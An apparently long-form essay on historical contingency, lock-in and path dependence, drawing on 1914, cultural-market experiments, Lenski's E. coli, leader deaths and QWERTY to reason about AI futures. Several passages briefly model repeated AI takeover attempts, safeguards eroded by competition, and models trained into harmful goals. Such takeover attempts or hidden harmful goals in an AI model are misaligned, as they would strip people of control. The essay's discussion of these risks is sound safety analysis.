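In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher of biology John Beatty distinguished two claims that people make when they call history contingent. One is unpredictability, meaning that the same starting point can lead to different results. The other is causal dependence on the past, meaning that a result depended on how a particular earlier event went. Either can hold without the other. Experts might be unable to predict which of two companies will build the first superhuman AI system, but if both would train it in the same way and with the same faults, little depends on who wins. Everyone might correctly predict which technical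 standard a regulator will choose, even though all later systems may depend on that choice.

Sewell writes that nobody could fully predict events from the gradual changes before them. Showing that later outcomes causally depended on those events requires separate evidence. This matters because people can change an outcome by influencing an event only if the outcome depends on it.

### Did the war of 1914 have to happen?

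Historians have tested these ideas most thoroughly on the First World War, because its trigger was so slight. In Sarajevo on 28 June 1914, an assassin threw a bomb at Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and missed him. The archduke then decided to visit the wounded. Nobody told his driver that the route had changed, so he took a wrong turn and stopped near another of the plotters, Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke and his wife. Within six weeks, five great powers were at war.

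In structural explanations of the First World War, the assassination in Sarajevo determined little more than when the war began. Alliances could draw the other powers into a quarrel between two states. The powers were in an arms race, and German generals expected Russia to be too strong to defeat once it finished rearming in about 1917. On this view, another crisis would have started the war if the assassination had not.

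The German historian Fritz Fischer also gave Sarajevo a small role, but for another reason. In *War of Illusions* (1969), he argued that Germany's leaders had been preparing for war since late 1912. If he was right, the war depended heavily on the choices of a small group in Berlin, who would have found another occasion for it if the archduke's driver hadn't taken a wrong turn.

Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), asks how the First World War came about rather than why. He thinks lists of background causes falsely suggest that pressure built steadily until war was inevitable. He follows decisions made in Belgrade, Vienna, St Petersburg, Berlin, Paris and London, many by people who badly misjudged how the others would respond. It also mattered that Princip killed Franz Ferdinand, who had opposed war with Serbia. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, proposed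 such a war 25 times in 1913, by the historian Hew Strachan's count. The assassination gave Conrad's side its justification and removed its most powerful opponent. Critics such as John Röhl reply that Clark understates how much Germany's leaders wanted war, and if they are right, the outcome was less open than he suggests.

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow makes the most explicit case for contingency in *Contingency, Catalysts, and International System Change* (2000). He argues that the First World War happened because several largely independent causal chains met. German leaders had come to fear Russia's growth, Austrian leaders had come to see Serbia as a threat to their empire's survival, and Russian leaders felt unable to back down as they had in an earlier Balkan crisis. Bury described chance as the collision of two independent causal chains, and Lebow's account has three. If,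 hypothetically, each attitude independently had a 50% chance of being in place in a given year, all three would coincide in one year out of eight on average.

That calculation assumes the chains were fully independent, though they influenced one another. Russia rearmed partly because it had given way to Germany in 1909, and it was this rearmament that frightened Berlin. Linked chains coincide more often than the multiplication suggests. But Lebow's second argument doesn't assume independence. He thinks the danger would have passed if peace had lasted another three years or so, because a rearmed Russia would have made Germany's plan of attack unworkable and its leaders might have turned to defence.

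### When crises keep coming

Triggers are often easy to replace. In February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and the United States bombed North Vietnam in response. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reportedly said afterwards that Pleikus were like streetcars, because anyone who missed one could catch the next.

Suppose a crisis comes every year and each has a 10% chance of leading to war, whatever happens in the others. The chance of war within 20 years is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Each crisis could go either way, and most would end peacefully, but war is likely from the start. If reforms halve the risk in each crisis, the chance over 20 years falls to 64%.

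| Years of danger | Chance of war at 10% a year | Chance of war at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 14% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92% |

If war comes in the seventh crisis, some historians could show that one minister's decision caused it and that a different decision would have kept the peace that summer. Others could show that a war was very likely within a generation. They would both be right, because the first group is explaining why war began when it did and the second is explaining why a war was likely at some point.

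With the same numbers, someone who ensures in advance that one of the 20 crises ends peacefully reduces the overall chance of war only from 87.8% to 86.5%, because 19 others remain. Halving the risk in every crisis reduces it to 64.2%, a cut more than seventeen times as large. Stopping a war that was about to start does more than securing one crisis in advance, since the next war is then ten years away on average. If other people use those years to remove the danger, the rescue becomes permanent.

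Much of the dispute over 1914 is therefore about how long the danger would have lasted. If the chance of war was 10% a year, Lebow's window of about three years gives a 27% chance overall, so peace would have been more likely than war without Sarajevo. A structural historian who thinks the same yearly risk would have lasted for decades should consider war almost certain.

The earlier crises offer some evidence about the yearly risk. The great powers avoided a general war in at least four crises between 1905 and 1913: two over Morocco, one over Bosnia and one over the Balkan Wars. If each had carried a 10% chance of general war, the chance of avoiding one in all four would have been 66%. If each had carried a 50% chance, it would have been 6%. This is evidence against the idea that Europe was always one incident away from war, though it fits a risk of 20% or 30% per crisis fairly well.

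Real crises also change the ones that follow. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 because the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Russia's retreat in 1909, by contrast, made it less willing to retreat again in 1914.

The first successful AI takeover would end the series, so the arithmetic supports lowering the risk of every attempt unless the dangerous period is short. That period would be closer to Lebow's window if it were a brief race to build a superintelligence, and closer to the bottom of the table if people lived for decades with systems that could each attempt a takeover.

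### Dafoe on competition and technology

Historians of technology have had their own version of this argument over *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. By the time Allan Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on it, people mostly used the term as an insult. He defended a moderate form of the view in a 2015 article and restated it ten years later in an interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was a director of safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

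Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions about what drives technological change depend on the scale they study. Those who look closely at particular inventors and meetings usually conclude that people's choices decide what gets built, while those who look at centuries usually conclude the opposite. He thinks both can be right. He compares the first group to people who can explain the ripples on a lake by studying wind and thrown stones, but who would be wrong to dismiss someone who has noticed that the tides follow the Moon.

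Dafoe explains large-scale patterns in history by military and economic competition. A community can ignore a new technology until another group gains an advantage from it, and then it has to adopt the technology or lose resources to that group. Jedlička cites the military historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through, but Dafoe replies that competition forces them to adopt the technology.

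Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the government restricted firearms and kept most foreigners out. Dafoe goes too far in saying that Japan forgot how to make guns, since matchlocks remained in use and farmers fired them to protect crops. But Japan did fall far behind the West in weapons. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. The Tokugawa policy had been a real choice, but it lasted only until a stronger power overruled it.

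But it lasted more than two centuries, helped by the sea around the islands. The pressure to adopt also varies. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption, because they fear attack or coercion. If so, leaders are freer to refuse when rivalry is weak or rivals reach an agreement.

Competition also acts only on differences that affect who wins. It may push every army to use AI, but it has little effect on whether commanders keep a way to switch the systems off, as long as the switch is almost no disadvantage in battle. The more a safeguard slows its owner down, the harder it is to keep. Safety methods that barely slow their users are therefore valuable even to someone who accepts most of Dafoe's argument. Dafoe also thinks a great deal depends on the ideas and character of key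 individuals at pivotal moments, which is partly why he went to work at DeepMind.

### Is the future of AI already written?

Ege Erdil and the other founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, defend a much stronger determinism. In their 2025 essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written*, they compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley. They argue that physical limits and economic incentives roughly determine which technologies people will develop and in what order. They think the full automation of work is coming and that people can choose only whether to hasten it.

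Their best evidence is simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after some ten thousand years apart, both had intensive farming, bureaucracies and monumental buildings.

The cases of Hall and Bell show that some inventions barely depend on who makes them, but they show much less about what happens next. Spain and the Aztec Empire were broadly similar, but only Spain had ocean-going ships and guns when they met. In most stories of AI catastrophe, too, who controls automation and whether its safeguards are ready in time matter more than whether it arrives. A five-year delay would be barely noticeable in a history of technology, but it could be long enough to find out whether a system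 is safe.

Others have criticized different parts of the essay. Kulveit replied that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together, which would let it steer. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, agrees that technology largely shapes society, but points out that Mechanize spends only a paragraph and a half on its second claim, that the automated world will be a good one, and offers no evidence for it. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

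Ilija Lichkovski answered the determinists by arguing that a few people and moments have far larger effects than the rest, so small differences at those points send history down different paths. *Human agency at stake* objects that this leans towards explaining history by the will of powerful individuals. His argument also has a gap, because showing that a person was decisive requires showing that nobody else would have done the same. Bell had an enormous effect on communications, but Gray was just behind him, so removing Bell might have changed little.

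### Petrov and Arkhipov

Lichkovski's strongest examples are two Soviet officers. One was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The sensors had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Lichkovski writes that full nuclear retaliation would have followed if Petrov had obeyed protocol.

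Specialists disagree about whether a missile warning from Stanislav Petrov in September 1983 would have led to a nuclear launch. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his warning would have gone to generals and then to political leaders. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that leaders could never have decided to launch on the evidence of one system, without confirmation from others such as ground radar, though the mission had an obvious interest in saying so. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied Soviet command systems, thought that leaders with only minutes to decide would have ordered retaliation. American false alarms in 1979 and 1980 ended when officers checked other sensors and found nothing. That supports the Russian account, but September 1983 was unusually tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that month.

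Petrov believed that his colleagues, who were career soldiers, would have passed the alarm on. Suppose there was a 50% chance that another officer would have done so, a 20% chance that the leaders would then have believed it before the radars contradicted it, and a 50% chance that they would have fired. The chance of nuclear war would have been 5%. These figures are invented, but they show how a decision can matter enormously even if the opposite decision would probably not have led to war.

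The evidence about Vasili Arkhipov is weaker still. In Ord's version, the submarine B-59 could not fire without Arkhipov's agreement. But the best-known eyewitness, the signals officer Vadim Orlov, described no vote. He remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, furiously ordering the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo while American ships dropped explosive charges around them, then calming down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer. In Arkhipov's own 1997 account, the danger came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and the captain thought an attack had begun. Other Soviet submarine commanders doubted Orlov's story.

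It is also unknown how the United States would have responded to a nuclear torpedo. On the same day, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, killing its pilot, and President Kennedy chose not to retaliate. That choice would have been far harder after a nuclear explosion among American warships.

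## Tests of whether small events change large outcomes

Nobody can rerun October 1962 with a different officer aboard the submarine B-59. The one outcome we have is weak evidence of how likely it was, because an event with a 5% chance still happens one time in twenty. Even several reruns would leave a lot of uncertainty. If eight independent runs all ended the same way, the true chance of that ending could still be as low as 69%, since eight matching runs would then happen about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

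Researchers have three ways around the problem. They can repeat a small piece of history many times under controlled conditions. They can look for real events whose outcome depended on something close to chance, such as whether an assassin's bullet hit. Or they can compare neighbouring places across an old border where rulers treated the two sides differently.

### Songs in parallel worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They recruited most of the participants through a site for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided into eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every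 song started with no downloads in each world. The researchers used the choices of people who saw no counts to measure each song's quality.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order and then in a single column with the most popular at the top. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share across all pairs of worlds. For example, a song with 10% of downloads in one world and 4% in another differs by 6 percentage points for that pair.

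Seeing other people's choices made the hits bigger in all eight worlds and made it harder to predict which songs would be hits. Both effects were stronger when the site ranked the songs. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

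These differences might not have lasted. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalysed the data and found that popularity was moving back towards quality when the experiment ended. Suppose only 15% of people would choose song A over song B if they chose alone, but by chance 95% of the first visitors choose A. If the next visitors give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them choose A. Later visitors see a smaller lead for A, so fewer of them choose it, and its share keeps falling towards 15%. A worse option can stay ahead only if its popularity persuades at least as large a share of newcomers to choose it as have chosen it so far. Van de Rijt also ran a longer experiment of this kind, and the better option won in every trial.

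Salganik and Watts had already tested a more extreme case. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, they showed 12,207 participants a chart that reversed the songs' true popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real, though the very best songs regained their popularity.

*The marginal majority effect* (2024) helps explain why some early leads last and others don't. People often respond to which option is ahead, even by a little, rather than to the size of its lead. Suppose that being ahead raises an option's share of new choices by 10 percentage points and being behind lowers it by 10. An option that would get 45% if neither were ahead then gets 55% when it is ahead, so it stays ahead. One that would get 35% gets only 45% when it is ahead, and soon falls behind. An early accident can therefore have a permanent effect when the options are close in quality, but not when one is clearly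 better.

### Opinions that could have gone to either party

Political opinions are a harder test than songs because people usually think they have reasons for their opinions. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments, each with ten worlds, on a total of 4,581 people, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Participants agreed or disagreed with up to 20 statements on unfamiliar subjects, such as robot lawyers and the licensing of jurors. They could see which party had been more likely to agree so far in eight of the ten worlds, but not in the other two.

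In the first experiment, the parties' rates of agreement differed by about 10 percentage points when people answered alone and by 21 to 29 points when they could see the trend. The result looked like an ordinary culture war, but on 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Across pairs of the eight worlds, the parties swapped sides on an issue 49% of the time, about as often as chance would predict.

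The first ten people to answer had a large influence. Their partisan lean on an issue correlated at 0.67 with the lean of everyone who followed. The lean in the worlds without influence predicted the later lean less well, and the paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in some places and 0.43 in another.

The second experiment used the same statements but offered a $100 prize for predicting which party would be more likely to agree. This seems to have made people think about the content of each issue, and 38% of their predictions went against the trend they could see. Social influence was weaker as a result, and the issues' own appeal now predicted the outcome better (0.69) than the first ten people's responses did (0.42).

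Macy and colleagues chose issues on which people had few existing opinions. They also showed participants only which party was ahead, not by how much, so that an early lead would be hard to reverse. They accept that religious and ideological commitments shape opinions on issues such as reproductive rights. The experiments therefore show that parties can end up on opposite sides by accident, but not how many real disagreements began that way.

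### Bacteria with a frozen past

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if someone replayed "life's tape" from an early point, the living world would turn out quite differently, and he regretted that nobody could do the experiment. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began a small version of it with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one clone. Every day his laboratory moves some of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and every 500 generations it freezes samples that scientists can later revive.

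*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that after more than 65,000 generations, all twelve populations grew faster than their ancestor and had larger cells. Many of the same genes had changed across populations, though rarely in exactly the same way. Most had become about equally good at living on glucose, but they differed much more on other foods. Half of the populations had evolved much higher mutation rates.

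The liquid contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in only one population began to eat it, and their numbers rose several-fold. The ability might have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had.

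Blount, Borland and Lenski tested this in 2008 by reviving frozen samples from 16 points in the population's past and letting them evolve again, thousands of times. Zimmer (2008) reports in *A New Step In Evolution* that the team tested some 40 trillion cells and found only a handful that could eat citrate. Citrate eaters appeared only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later. So at least one earlier mutation had made the ability much more likely, roughly 11,000 generations before the bacteria visibly changed. That mutation would not have counted as a historical event under Sewell's definition, which requires that people notice the event at the time.

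The opportunity did not grow steadily either. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that eating citrate would have been slightly useful to the ancestor. But at first, any bacterium with the ability would have lost out to others that were rapidly getting better at growing on glucose, and those improvements then made the ability harmful. Later mutations made it slightly useful again, and by then competition had eased enough for weak citrate eaters to survive and improve.

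Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question whether the trait was so contingent. They acknowledge that no other population in Lenski's experiment has evolved it, but they had helped to produce citrate eaters in a separate experiment by selecting for them directly. Blount and colleagues reply that this took prolonged and intense selection. I think the two results are compatible. A weak ability to eat citrate gives little advantage when glucose is available, so it matters which other mutations a population has. The same ability gives a large advantage if citrate is almost the only food, and it then evolves more reliably.

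The revived populations show whether an outcome depended on something earlier, while another design tests whether different pasts still matter after conditions change. Researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations, made three copies of each, and grew all 36 on maltose instead of glucose. At first some were much fitter than others, but after 1,000 generations they were nearly equal, so the new environment had mostly erased the effect of their different histories on fitness.

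Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 such studies of 17 species. Overall fitness was usually more repeatable than physical traits or genes. Populations were less likely to end up alike if they had spent longer apart or had lived in less similar environments.

### When leaders die

One way to test whether leaders affect economic growth, without being able to rerun a country's history, is to study leaders' deaths whose timing has nothing to do with politics. Comparing growth under different leaders would be misleading, because a recession can make a leader lose an election and a boom can prevent a coup. A heart attack or plane crash is much less likely to depend on the economy.

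Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, identified 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, and for whom they had growth figures. They compared each country's average growth in the years before and after the death, and found that the change was often larger than the country's usual ups and downs. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Over twenty years, that would make a country about a third richer than under the other leader.

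The effect on growth came from autocracies, and it was especially strong where no parties or legislature could oppose the leader. Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies, but democratic leaders may still affect growth, because the test compares each leader with the next one. If elections tend to produce successors who resemble their predecessors, growth will barely change even if either leader could have changed it. Jones and Olken also found no unusual change in wars after leaders' deaths, but wars are too rare to learn much from 57 deaths.

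Jones and Olken's second study, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), compared 59 successful assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004 with failed ones. Whether an attempt happens depends on politics, but once someone has fired a gun or set off a bomb, luck largely decides whether the leader dies. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking.

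An autocracy was about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after a successful assassination attempt on its leader than after a failed one. The study found no comparable effect on institutions when the target led a democracy. Killing a leader seemed to intensify small conflicts but may have helped to end large ones.

Part of the 13-point gap could come from the failed attempts, since a ruler who survives one may become more repressive. The gap is also an average over very different countries, and most assassinations of autocrats did not produce a democracy. Still, small differences in aim sometimes seem to have changed how a country was governed for years afterwards.

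### A border in Peru

From 1573 to 1812, Spain forced more than 200 indigenous communities in the Andes to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), the economist Melissa Dell compared modern households just inside the old boundary of this system, the *mita*, with those just outside, along a stretch where the land and people had been similar beforehand. Households inside consumed about 25% less, and their children were about 6 percentage points more likely to have stunted growth.

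In Dell's explanation, Spanish officials kept large estates out of the *mita* area because the estates competed with the mines for workers. Outside the area, powerful landowners had secure title to their land and lobbied for roads. Long after the forced labour ended, places inside the boundary still had fewer roads and a larger share of subsistence farmers.

Many other economists have linked old institutions to modern outcomes, and Morgan Kelly criticised their statistics in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so 200 districts may provide only as much independent evidence as 20. Two unrelated patterns can also look closely connected if each varies smoothly across a map. Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals and replaced their historical variables with smoothly varying random patterns. In many cases the random pattern explained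 the modern outcome better than the historical variable.

Hans-Joachim Voth and other defenders of this research reply that many of the studies compare places within a small region and support their statistics with separate historical evidence. This defence is strongest for studies such as Dell's, which compare neighbouring places instead of correlating patterns across a whole continent. But Dell studied only one border, and anything else that changed there could be part of the explanation. Researchers are also more likely to publish a study of a border that had lasting effects than of one that didn't.

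The *mita* lasted nearly 240 years and took a large share of the workforce, so it was not a small event. Dell's study is evidence that a policy's effects can outlive it by two centuries. Even if she is entirely right, the study doesn't show that a slight change at the start would have led to a different outcome.

### A papal election in a classroom

Ada Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, has her students act out the papal election of 1492. They play cardinals and the rulers and agents who try to influence them, each with their own goals and resources. In Palmer's account, the same few powerful cardinals are always serious contenders and a war always follows, but the winner and the alliances in the war vary. She concludes that the pressures of the time made some crisis unavoidable, while individuals, even minor ones, helped decide which crisis it would be.

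This is an illustration and not an experiment. Palmer wrote the roles, so the war may recur because she built the rivalries into them.

### What recurred and what varied

| | Recurred | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | A few big hits; the best songs rarely failed | Which other songs became popular |
| Opinions | A wide gap between the parties | Which party took which side |
| Bacteria | Faster growth and larger cells | Exact mutations; the ability to eat citrate |
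| Papal election | A war; the same strong contenders | The pope and the alliances |

The general form of an outcome usually recurred, while the particular winner or side varied. Some entries in the right-hand column are more than details, though. The ability to eat citrate changed how the population that evolved it lived and what it could evolve next, and which party supports an issue may decide whether it becomes law.

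Outcomes also varied less when steady pressures were strong relative to the influence of early accidents. When Macy and colleagues made people think harder about the issues, the first ten answers mattered less. Strong selection for eating citrate made a rare result easier to repeat. Jones and Olken's results suggest that democratic institutions may have a similar effect when they limit what one leader can change.

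For AI, this suggests looking at the conditions around each choice. If two technical standards for AI agents cost about the same and companies mostly copy whichever is ahead, a few early adopters could decide which one everyone uses. They would have much less influence if the safer standard cost twice as much. The character of a company's chief executive should matter more where no board or regulator can overrule them. These predictions rest on analogy, but they are specific enough to test.

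These studies can't establish whether small events could change whether humans keep control over AI. There are no earlier transitions to advanced AI to compare, and nobody knows how strong the relevant pressures will be. The experiments with songs and opinions were also brief, and their designers chose unfamiliar options so that early influence could matter. Unlike bacteria, governments can sometimes see where they are heading and agree to stop.

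Researchers could get closer to an answer by experimenting on AI systems. Vaid's twelve networks of agents were already similar to parallel worlds. Developers also save copies of a model during training, much as Lenski's laboratory freezes bacteria. If a finished model turned out to have a harmful goal, they could restart training many times from earlier copies, changing only the random order of the data, and see when the goal became likely. This could show whether the goal was an accident of one training run or something the training method produces almost every time. It would not show how companies and governments would react to the discovery, since their reaction can't be rerun.

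## Path dependence and how early choices become hard to reverse

In the experiments on songs and opinions, the first people to choose influenced those who came later, but only while the experiment ran. Some early choices have lasted far longer. English-language keyboards still have the letters QWERTY in the top row because a typewriter of the 1870s did. This is an example of *path dependence*, a process in which early events limit which later outcomes are possible. *Lock-in* is a large and lasting reduction in the range of likely outcomes.

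### Why a small lead can grow

Under *increasing returns*, a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Engineers learn to improve it, and a product like the telephone is more useful when more people have one (a network effect). People who have paid for equipment or training that suits only one system have a sunk cost, and would have to pay again to switch. People also tend to choose what they expect others to choose, so a forecast of success can help bring it about. Popularity can also make a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams, so buyers turn to something else.

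*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how these effects can lock in a technology that gained its lead by chance. *Path Dependence* (Puffert) gives a simple numerical example. Users arrive one at a time and choose technology A or B. If nobody has adopted either, half of the users would get a benefit of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other half the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its benefit to the next user by 1. While the totals are close, users choose their favourite. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even users who would otherwise prefer B benefit more from A, so everyone chooses A from then on.

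If users arrive in random order, one technology gets 21 adoptions ahead after 441 adoptions on average (21²). Someone who knew exactly what both groups wanted still couldn't predict which technology would win. Reversing the result gets more expensive over time. When A is 50 adoptions ahead, a government would have to pay each person who prefers B a subsidy of 3 to choose it, and when A is 200 ahead, a subsidy of 18.

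In an early version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur imagined an island where people have just started to drive, with no rule about which side of the road to use. A dog running into the road might help determine which side everyone ends up on.

### The Pólya urn

A simpler model shows how much the first few steps can influence the outcome. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to have gained two reds, two blues or one of each. After *n* draws, every number of added reds from 0 to *n* is equally likely. Over many draws, the share of red settles at a value that is equally likely to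 be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Now imagine thousands of these urns. The variance of the share of red measures how much the urns differ from one another. It is *n*/(12(*n* + 2)) after *n* draws and 1/12 in the long run. Dividing the first by the second gives the part of the final variance that is already settled:

settled part = *n*/(*n* + 2)

| Draws so far | Part already settled | Part added by the latest draw |
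|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% |
| 8 | 80% | 2.2% |
| 18 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 98 | 98% | 0.02% |

The first draw has about 1,650 times as much effect as the 98th, though each adds a single ball under the same rule. If the first ball is red, there is a 75% chance that most of the balls end up red. Someone watching the first draw would have no reason to think it was important.

The two colours in the urn are equally good, but real options seldom are, and van de Rijt found that a better option can overcome a bad start. Both colours can also remain in the basic urn. If a colour's advantage grows fast enough with its share, one colour ends up with nearly all the balls, which is closer to what happened with keyboards.

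### How QWERTY won

The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the QWERTY layout to Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee. Sholes rearranged his typewriter's keys to stop the type bars from jamming, and in 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs avoided jamming altogether. One keyboard, the "Ideal", had the letters DHIATENSOR in its home row, enough to write over 70% of English words.

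Teachers developed touch typing in the late 1880s for Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that trained typists could use. By the mid-1890s, manufacturers were moving to QWERTY even though newer machines no longer needed it.

David emphasised that switching keyboards was getting cheaper for manufacturers but harder for typists, who would have to relearn their skill. So manufacturers adapted their machines to typists' habits. David thought expectations also helped QWERTY, because its tiny early lead grew once people believed it would win.

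### Was it a mistake?

David called QWERTY "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak layout and recovered the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that these experiments were unreliable, and cited studies in which Dvorak's advantage was 2% to 6%. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Even a real advantage may not justify switching. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes someone who types for two hours a day 5% faster, they save about six minutes a day and need about 1,000 working days to make up the time.

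In a later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated three claims that people make about path dependence:

- An early choice lasts, but nothing else would have been better (first degree).
- An early choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known (second degree).
- People could have known about a better option that was worth the cost of switching, and they still failed to take it (third degree).

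Only third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable error. Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare in markets because someone can usually make money by correcting the error.

They illustrate this with another of Arthur's examples. Technology A gives its first ten users a benefit of 10 each, and the benefit rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but rises by 3. Every user in turn chooses A, although 100 users would together get 1,750 from B and only 1,450 from A. But if a company owned B, it could pay the first ten users 6 each and the next ten 3 each, a total of 90, to make B as attractive to them as A is to its first users. It could then recover the money from later users.

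Something similar happened with video recorders. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but rival VHS machines, which could record for longer, outsold it within months of arriving in 1977. Laboratory evidence also favours the critics. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no market in their experiments that stayed with an inferior product.

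Puffert replies that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's main point about QWERTY's early success, which was that typing schools taught touch typing for that keyboard first. Manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but the critics gave no evidence that they did. He also thinks the critics attacked a claim that David and Arthur had barely made. David and Arthur used "lock-in" to mean an outcome that nobody could profitably undo, often because people had committed themselves before they knew how the options compared.

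The critics seem to be right that QWERTY is not a serious mistake, and Puffert is right that history still determined which keyboard people use. For AI, an error that nobody could have foreseen might be just as disastrous as an avoidable one. Better coordination can fix an avoidable error, but the best protection against an unforeseeable one is to delay commitments that would be hard to reverse. The market can correct an error only if someone owns the better alternative and expects to profit from it. A company can subsidise its own video format because it expects to earn royalties as the format spreads, but nobody owns the practice of keeping a human in charge of an AI system, so nobody would earn royalties from promoting it.

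### Railway gauges and nuclear reactors

More than half of the world's railways have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. George Stephenson had worked with that gauge on a mining tramway near Newcastle, and he used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. The rival team for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Later lines were built to the same gauge as their neighbours so that trains could travel from one to another.

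Britain's Great Western Railway chose a gauge of just over seven feet. Its trains outperformed their rivals in official trials in the 1840s, but Stephenson's gauge already had about seven times as much track. Parliament's Gauge Act of 1846 therefore required most new passenger lines in Great Britain to use Stephenson's gauge. Jedlička gives the Act as an example of a single political decision that settled an industry's path. The Act settled the direction, but the Great Western kept some of its broad-gauge track until 1892.

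Many engineers today would prefer a wider gauge than Stephenson's, but not enough to justify paying for the conversion. Having several gauges has cost more than having one that is slightly too narrow. Puffert reports an estimate of $5 billion to convert Spain's network, which uses a different gauge from France's. He blames the differing gauges on limited foresight, since early builders were planning local lines and didn't expect them to meet. Railways could change quickly when they cooperated. In 1886 companies across the American South narrowed thousands of miles of track by three inches in about two days.

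The early choice of a nuclear reactor design may have kept engineers from learning how good the alternatives were. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water for cooling. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this light-water design won because American engineers had already developed it for submarines. During the Cold War, the US government cared more about quickly demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear energy than about finding the best design. Engineers then learned more about light water from each reactor they built, which made it the sensible choice for the next one. Cowan thought other designs might have been better with the same amount of development.

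That claim is hard to test because nobody developed the other designs as much. Liebowitz and Margolis make this objection to a similar claim about electric cars, and conclude that such claims can be neither proved nor disproved. Still, this uncertainty is a drawback of choosing early, because developers who put nearly all their effort into one way of building AI may never learn whether a safer way would have worked.

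### Why politics corrects itself less

Even the critics limit their conclusion to private markets. Margolis and Liebowitz write in *Path Dependence* (1998) that less is known about other settings. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argues that lock-in should be more common in politics than in markets.

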